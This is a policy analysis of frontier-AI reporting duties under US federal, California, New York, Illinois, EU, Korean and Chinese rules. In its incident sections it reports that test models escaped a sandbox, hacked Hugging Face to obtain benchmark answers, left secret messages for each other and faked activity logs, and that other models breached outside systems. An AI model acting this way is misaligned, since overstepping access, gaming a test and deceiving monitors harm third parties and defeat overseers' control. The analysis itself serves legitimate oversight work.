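In October 2024 Bullock predicted that BIS would probably adopt an amended version of the rule soon. He thought reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration changed course. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November and revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, 101 days after the comment period closed. BIS had not issued a final rule by then.

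BIS published its proposal more than ten months after the order, which left the Biden administration little time to finish the rule. Even a final rule issued that autumn would have been vulnerable, because the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel recent rules by a simple majority in each house, with the President's signature. The survey power in section 705 was also due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

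Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but it did not repeal section 705 or cancel the older order that delegated the survey power to the Commerce Department, so BIS could have continued with the rule or sent companies another survey.

The government apparently never withdrew the proposal with a notice in the Federal Register. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a page on a private site that follows federal rules, lists the original proposal but no final rule or withdrawal notice. Agencies can also record a withdrawal in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that withdrawn rules appear there among "completed" actions.

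BIS never finished the rule, so the quarterly reports never began. The 2024 survey is the only compulsory reporting known to have taken place under section 4.2. There is no public sign that BIS sent another survey after Trump took office, but one could have gone unnoticed because the answers are confidential.

When the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to two models in June 2026, it cited its export-control powers instead, according to Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). The non-profit sent the request to BIS in August 2026 to get the text of the administration's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, because the White House had declined to disclose the framework's contents or which companies had joined.

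## Reports due on a schedule or before a release

With SB 53, California became the first American state to require frontier developers to file documents even when no incident has occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice, which SB 53 tries to follow. Committee staff at the California State Assembly said SB 53 takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The legislature acted because, although the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, some gave too little information or gave it inconsistently.

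### California's three documents

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. Under the statute, which AGORA reproduces, the framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them;
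- applying safeguards based on those tests;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
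- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

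Each developer chooses its own thresholds. One might add safeguards once a model can save a trained biologist a few weeks of work, while another might wait until a model can guide a beginner through the whole process. Both could comply with SB 53. The state does not approve frameworks, and no agency has a duty to review them.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may learn of a weaker safeguard only after the company has adopted it. A company can also keep its legal promises separate from its voluntary ones, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

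Every frontier developer must also publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and the company's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took under its framework. Developers may put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

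"Release" here means making the model available to a third party, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. A developer that uses a model only internally therefore does not have to publish a report.

The third document SB 53 requires is a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of a developer's models. Large developers must send it to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and explain in writing. A developer that had made no assessment would arguably have nothing to summarise. But its framework must describe how it assesses these risks, and it must follow that framework, so skipping the assessments would risk breaking the law.

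Only agency staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and California's public records law does not apply to them. The agency must publish yearly figures on safety incidents but is not required to publish any on the summaries, so the public may never learn what the summaries contain.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction where they can do so safely, and keep the full text for five years.

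### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed an earlier version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which the legislature finished passing on 11 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, on the New York State Senate's website, replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as versions of one template.

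| Document | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Public since January 2026 | Public from 1 January 2027 | Public from 1 January 2028 |
| Release report | Public by the day of release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months to the Office of Emergency Services, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months to DIGIT, or on a schedule DIGIT accepts | Every three months to the state emergency management agency, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
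| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |

New York's bill requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten subjects, but California's statute doesn't include that phrase. New York may therefore find it easier to challenge a vague framework, though neither law defines how much detail is enough.

DIGIT does not automatically receive each framework, but it may make rules requiring developers to send copies. It will get help from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which Hochul announced with $55 million in donations and capital, according to Infobae. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported DIGIT's first full-time hire in September, a little over three months before the law takes effect.

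The internal-use summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter under DIGIT's current guidance, according to the National Law Review. The bill's exemption from public-records requests is meant to cover them, but it refers to summaries under section 1421 of the act, and the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake.

New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must list the company's names, offices and contact people, and anyone who owns at least 5 percent of it (or at least 50 percent if the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded). The required contents don't cover the models themselves, but DIGIT can ask for more information. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, and those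 companies share the cost of running the programme.

Companies have until 1 January 2027 to complete this registration, through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), published after Hochul's announcement in September, described registration as compulsory in November 2026, but the bill has no November deadline.

Illinois requires a similar disclosure statement, also from 1 January 2027. The final wording should match the version on the Illinois General Assembly's website, because LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no later amendments and the House passed the bill 110 to 0 on 27 May 2026.

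Illinois's release reports and internal-use summaries appear to be due from 1 January 2027, because the bill gives no separate date for them. It sets 1 January 2028 for the framework and for the yearly outside audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the main addition to the other states' rules. Lawyers may disagree about the release reports, though. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the 2028 date for transparency reporting, and a large developer's release report must summarise assessments made under its framework, which Illinois won't require until then. A cautious company would file from 2027, especially as it must publish nearly the same report in California and New York.

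### The European Union

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute reaches the systemic-risk threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts. The provider can contest the classification in the same notice.

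The act then requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft, but gives little detail. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to supply it, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models in the systemic-risk tier, and the two main documents it requires from signatories are a safety framework and a model report.

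A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Within five business days of confirming it, the signatory must give a copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The framework must define risk levels in measurable terms and estimate when the company's models will reach levels they have not yet reached, which SB 53 does not require. The signatory must reassess its framework at least every twelve months.

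The Code names four risks that signatories must always consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The American laws have no separate category for manipulation.

The model report describes the model and how the company intends it to behave, explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and documents the tests and safeguards behind that decision. It must include any reports the company has from outside evaluators. The company submits the model report to the AI Office by the day of release, although a company acting in good faith can submit an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to finish. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

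In the EU, the AI Office receives developers' frameworks and model reports without redactions, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets summaries only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires developers to publish both documents but allows redactions, and it has no routine procedure for officials to read the full versions.

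Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the Code gives a company a clearer path to compliance, but a company that doesn't sign must still assess its models and meet the act's other duties. It must show the Commission that it complies by other means, for example by comparing its own practices with the Code and explaining the differences. In its guidelines, the Commission warns these companies to expect more requests for information.

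### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the operator of a system above its compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who can make this filing for them. As with the European duty, the report goes to officials rather than to the public.

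Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This requirement applies regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. For a large language model, the company normally applies through the regulator's provincial office before launch. It submits information about its training data and safeguards and tests the model's answers. A 2024 technical standard recommended at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and commercial violations.

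China's regulator had completed filings for 346 services by the end of March 2025. Officials can withhold acceptance until a company changes its model, so the filing works much like a licence. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets a company release a model as soon as it publishes the required report. But China's procedure mainly covers the content a service gives its users, and a company could pass it without studying most of the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

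### One model from training to release

Suppose a software company with $2 billion in annual revenue has never trained a frontier model. On 1 March 2027 it decides to train one with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using staff in California, New York and Illinois. It has signed the European Code and plans to sell the model in Europe. Training starts on 1 April, employees begin using the model on 1 July, and the company releases it everywhere on 1 November.

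| Latest date | Document | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 March 2027 | Notice that the model will pass the European threshold | European Commission |
| 1 April 2027 | Disclosure statements | DIGIT and the Illinois agency |
| 1 April 2027 | Safety framework for California and New York | Public |
| 19 April 2027 | Framework under the European Code, which the company must confirm by 12 April | EU AI Office |
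| About 1 October 2027 | First internal-use summaries | California's Office of Emergency Services and the Illinois agency |
| 30 October 2027 | Internal-use summary for July to September | DIGIT |
| 1 November 2027 | Release report with risk summaries | Public |
| 1 November 2027 | Model report under the European Code | EU AI Office |
| 1 January 2028 | Safety framework for Illinois | Public |
| 30 January 2028 | Internal-use summary for October to December | DIGIT |
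| 1 April 2028 | Renewed disclosure statement | Illinois agency |
| 1 May 2028 | Updated model report, if this is still among the company's most capable models | EU AI Office |

The October dates for California and Illinois assume that the company counts three months from the start of internal use, since neither law sets fixed dates. One framework can serve several jurisdictions if it covers all their requirements. The table leaves out documents that Europe requires for ordinary general-purpose models, such as a public summary of the training data.

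The European Commission learns about this model before training begins. The American states receive the company's name and general framework in April, but the first required document on this model's risks may not arrive until October. Under the federal rule that the Commerce Department abandoned, the company would have had to report the training run by 15 April.

### How the published frameworks score

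In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published an evaluation of twelve companies' frameworks. Its researchers based their 65 criteria on established practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 percent. Companies generally did not set numerical limits on acceptable risk, name the capabilities that would make them pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks.

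A low score does not mean a company broke the law. SB 53 had not taken effect when the study appeared, and SaferAI was measuring good risk management rather than legal compliance. A company could score badly for having no numerical risk limit and still comply with SB 53, which doesn't require one. SaferAI also scored written policies, so a company that carefully followed a modest framework could score below one that ignored an ambitious framework.

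Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) used a four-level scale to compare SB 53 itself with ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship. It found that the law matched them only partially or vaguely. This fits SaferAI's results, because a statute that demands so little gives companies little legal reason to write stronger frameworks. But the ten principles are much broader than SB 53's purpose. A law about catastrophic risk would probably score poorly on data stewardship even if it worked as intended.

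Neither study shows whether each company's published documents contain everything SB 53 requires. Finding out would mean checking each framework against the ten subjects and each release report against the list of required contents. Even then, an outsider could confirm that a summary of risk tests exists but not that it is accurate.

### The objection that disclosure rewards paperwork

Critics of disclosure rules worry that companies will get better at writing documents without making their models safer. SB 53 gives companies some reason to do this. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so it takes on more legal risk by making a specific, useful promise than a vague one. For example, if it promises that three outside teams will test every model for two weeks, a ten-day test is a violation, but almost any testing would satisfy a promise of "appropriate external testing."

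The National Law Review advises developers to assign someone to each commitment and to keep evidence of how test results affected decisions. A company that has to produce such evidence may find it harder to skip a test or ignore a bad result.

Supporters argue that governments need the information to write better rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents disclosure as groundwork for future AI policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, similarly argues that acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices in the meantime and gives the government evidence about them. Some of the people involved have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, so they know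 the subject well but aren't all disinterested.

The Carnegie report also acknowledges that California has not yet settled how much detail frameworks should include and needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Without that system, officials could collect reports for years and still be unable to tell which are accurate.

The paperwork objection is strongest for the frameworks, because companies choose both the promises and the wording. It is weaker for release reports, since researchers can test a public model and compare their results with the developer's. All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The internal-use summaries are the hardest to judge, because almost nobody outside the company and the receiving agency can see the summary or the model.

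CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation. If all companies had to cover the same subjects in their frameworks, comparing them would at least make a missing threshold or an unusually vague safeguard easier to notice.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information.

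Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own products. States have a much harder time defending laws that make companies express opinions, particularly on controversial subjects.

The federal appeals court that covers California has ruled against the state in two related cases. In August 2024, it held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that California probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses assess how their products might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. Its reason was that companies had to give opinions about potential harm. The next month, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and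 moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism.

A developer could argue that SB 53 is similar because it also makes companies assess how their products might cause harm. The requirement to report basic facts about a release, such as the date and supported languages, would probably survive a legal challenge. The risk assessment requirement is more vulnerable because experts disagree about how dangerous these models are, and a company might not believe that its model poses any catastrophic risk.

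California could reply that the earlier laws pushed companies to judge lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network is closer to a product safety test than to an opinion about extremism. SB 53 also lets each company choose its own thresholds. This reply seems stronger for test results than for a company's overall judgement of risk, and it is weaker for biological risks, where the model's dangerous output may be text.

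In December 2025, xAI challenged a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. But a description of training data is mostly factual, so the decision gives limited guidance on risk assessments.

No court appears to have ruled on a free-speech challenge to the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. New York's bill has a severability clause, so if a court struck down the risk-summary requirement, developers would still have to register and publish the basic facts about each model.

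## Reports of safety incidents

Unlike safety frameworks and release reports, incident reports are due only after an event that fits a legal definition, so that definition largely determines what the authorities learn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts whose advice SB 53 tries to follow, recommended a system for reporting harm that appears once AI models are in use. But the incidents that most alarmed lawmakers in 2026 happened during companies' own tests.

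### What counts as an incident

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
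- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's complete weights if nobody is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk presumably becomes reportable only when it reaches the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only category of reportable incident that requires no actual harm. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer can test whether a model will lie without having to report every lie.

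New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's definition, and Illinois's act is built on the same template. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act went further. Both covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, and the critical failure of a developer's controls. The event had to show an increased risk of very serious harm but did not have to hurt anyone.

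The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

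The European rules also cover serious harm to mental health. If a chatbot's advice contributed to a user's suicide, its developer might have to report the death in Europe. California's SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the developer had not lost control of the model.

### Deadlines and recipients

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
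| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
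| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |

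The European periods apply to companies that signed the Code. The AI Act itself requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. A company that found strange network traffic could argue that it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident. New York's law leaves less room for this argument because its period can start once the company has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under the European Code, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

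None of these periods starts when the incident happens, so a company that monitors its models badly may have longer to report an escape than one that notices it within minutes. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, noted in a letter to OpenAI about the July intrusion into Hugging Face that the attack apparently took place several days before OpenAI knew about it. But counting from the incident would be worse, because a company that discovered an old incident would already have missed the deadline.

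### What the reports contain and who can read them

A Californian report needs only four items, according to the text of the reporting section published by CounselStack:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it involved internal use of a model.

The developer does not have to explain the cause, name the people or companies affected, or describe how it will prevent a repeat. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to.

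The European Code requires much more. The company must describe the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model's role, the company's response and, eventually, the root cause. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. Regular updates suit AI incidents better than a single early report, since investigators may need weeks to reconstruct what a model did.

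In California, developers file incident reports through an online portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which hosts the portal, also invites the public to submit confidential reports. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. SB 53 doesn't require either to investigate.

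It also doesn't require the developer to tell the victim. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to give notice, but it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

California exempts the incident reports from its public records law. Instead, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of agency reports. Anonymity may be hard to preserve with so few companies. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI.

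### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym and reduced the models' usual refusals to carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model not yet released, according to OpenAI's statement as quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

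OpenAI ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only internet access was through a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with the help of stolen credentials.

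OpenAI's models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators. Hugging Face itself stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, which rules out the first three categories in SB 53. The law's exception for safety evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only when the evaluation was designed to make the model deceive its developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED read the exception too broadly when it concluded that the law expressly excluded this kind of evaluation.

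The research non-profit METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking logs looks very much like using a deceptive technique against OpenAI to subvert monitoring.

The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the July incident involved both. OpenAI could reply that breaking into one company to look for test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion in property. No court has decided what "materially increased" means here, but the argument that OpenAI had to report is stronger than it appears in most public accounts.

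State officials reached the opposite conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". According to a transcript from CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan then listed the law's tests for computing power, spending, casualties and damage, but she and Snow didn't discuss deception. The summary of SB 53 in the legislature's background paper also omitted it. METR didn't publish its findings until 26 August, so officials may not have known about the faked logs when Snow spoke.

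If the deception category applied and OpenAI knew about the logs by 21 July, its report was due by 5 August. If it learned of them only from METR's published findings, it had until 10 September.

The European Code is easier to apply. OpenAI signed it, and it names cyberattacks. A five-day reporting period starting on 21 July would have ended on 26 July. OpenAI might still have argued that the breach was not serious enough to require a report. The Commission could not fine anyone until August.

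### Anthropic's breaches and the Medicare portal

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests. It announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, according to the California Assembly's paper. The models had reached the open internet because a test environment was misconfigured.

California's definition fits these breaches less well. As with Hugging Face, there are no known injuries. If the test environment was open by mistake, the models didn't need to deceive Anthropic to leave it. A report would have been due only if Anthropic found other evidence that the models had hidden their actions. It is also unclear whether the models passed SB 53's compute threshold, because LawAI's January list did not include Anthropic. In Europe, the breaches could count as cyberattacks even if the models had not tried to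 escape.

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to California, because it involved no death, injury or qualifying deception, and the law would not have required a report to Australia in any case.

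The table shows when reports on each event would have been due if it had met the relevant definition. New York's law was not in force, so its dates are hypothetical. The Medicare row assumes that OpenAI learned of the access on the last day of August, which gives the company as much time as possible.

| Event | Latest date of discovery | California | New York | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
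| Hugging Face intrusion | 21 July | 5 August | 24 July | 26 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches | 30 July | 14 August | 2 August | 4 August |
| Medicare portal | 31 August | 15 September | 3 September | 5 September |

Even on this generous assumption, a notice on 10 September would have been late under New York's rule and the European Code. It could have been on time under California's rule, depending on when in August OpenAI made the discovery.

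### What the companies reported

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. Snow gave no number but said the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic. He acknowledged that officials knew of the summer's incidents through voluntary public disclosure rather than legally required reports. His agency had since briefed developers on their obligations under SB 53. According to Mission Local, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

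An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, according to KQED. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether it filed a report with the EU's AI Office. The Code does not require the office to publish such reports, so either company could have filed one without it becoming public.

Both companies voluntarily disclosed a good deal, and officials learned more from this than they would have from California's four-item form. But a company that discloses voluntarily can choose what to leave out. OpenAI limited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked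 or how the company had responded. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had refused to release its logs.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He said the company had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

### Near misses

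Aviation regulators learned the value of reporting near misses after a fatal crash. In December 1974 a TWA crew bound for Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an approach instruction and flew into a ridge in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but TWA never received the warning.

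American aircraft operators must immediately notify the accident investigation board of certain dangerous events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. Pilots and other staff can also voluntarily report less serious mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has collected more than two million reports since 1976.

Under SB 53, developers mostly don't have to report an incident until it has caused harm. When a model breaks out of a test environment and attacks a company, other developers could check their own systems for the same weakness. Anthropic found its three breaches because it went looking after OpenAI's announcement. Without that announcement, Anthropic might have found them much later.

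Cal OES defends a narrower law, and its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable for ordinary hacking, which other laws already cover, but less convincing for an attack by the developer's own model, because frontier laws are meant to cover that kind of event.

State policy has since moved towards wider reporting. In September, Newsom asked his agencies to recommend how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his expert panel recommended expanding the reporting duty and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). OpenAI itself had called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards"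 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

"Loss of control" will be hard to define. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase in the Hugging Face case. In comments quoted by Common Dreams, she blamed the way the models pursued a task OpenAI had given them on a faulty reward function, the scoring rule that a model learns to satisfy. On her view, a company could honestly deny that it had lost control of its models. Lawmakers could avoid this dispute by basing the reporting duty on something observable, such as a model accessing an outside computer system without the system owner's permission. That definition would have covered all three events, whatever the reason for the models' behaviour.

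### Confidentiality and protection for people who report

Pilots trusted NASA's system partly because NASA couldn't punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect the reports in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to their regulator. NASA took over, and it removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

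Congress adopted a similar principle in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Under the law, governments may not take enforcement action against a company using information they obtained solely through its mandatory report, but they can still act on evidence from other sources.

SB 53 keeps reports out of public view, but it doesn't give developers this protection. Cal OES can pass a report to state agencies, and the Attorney General enforces the law. A company unsure whether an incident qualifies therefore has a reason to decide it doesn't.

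Bonta's lawsuit may make companies more cautious about publishing incidents, since they could conclude that doing so invites a lawsuit. OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But Bonta is suing over OpenAI's security and its public statements, and a promise never to act on disclosed incidents would let a company escape responsibility by disclosing them first. The 2022 law is a better compromise because it protects the report but not the underlying conduct.

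Employees who report an incident need protection because their company may be hiding it. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

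The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds faked logs may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The November recommendations would extend the protection to contractors and former employees. A wider definition of incidents would also help the employees already covered, because hiding a near miss would then violate the act.

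### Duplicate reports and too many reports

In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements already in effect for reporting cyber incidents. They used different definitions, deadlines and forms, so a company could spend the first days after an attack working out which agencies to notify.

From January 2027, a single incident could require a frontier developer to report to New York's DIGIT within 72 hours, the AI Office within five days and Cal OES within 15 days, and also to Illinois. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of its own, but the law has no such procedure for a report filed in another state, even though New York's deadline is much shorter.

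The states could solve most of this with a shared form, since their definitions are so similar. A federal reporting law, such as the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, could also solve most of it.

Expanding California's definition would increase the risk of too many reports. After Europe's general data protection law took effect in 2018, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches, Britain's data regulator received about 500 calls a week from organisations. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an official that the breach didn't need reporting. Companies were calling before they had assessed the breach because they were afraid of missing the deadline. A 48-hour deadline and a vague definition would encourage AI developers to do the same.

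Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", a number of reports that a small office could still read. But according to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the secret message board inside OpenAI's systems, and around 700 of them joined the attack. If a law counted every unauthorised action by every agent as a separate incident, one faulty test could produce hundreds of reports.

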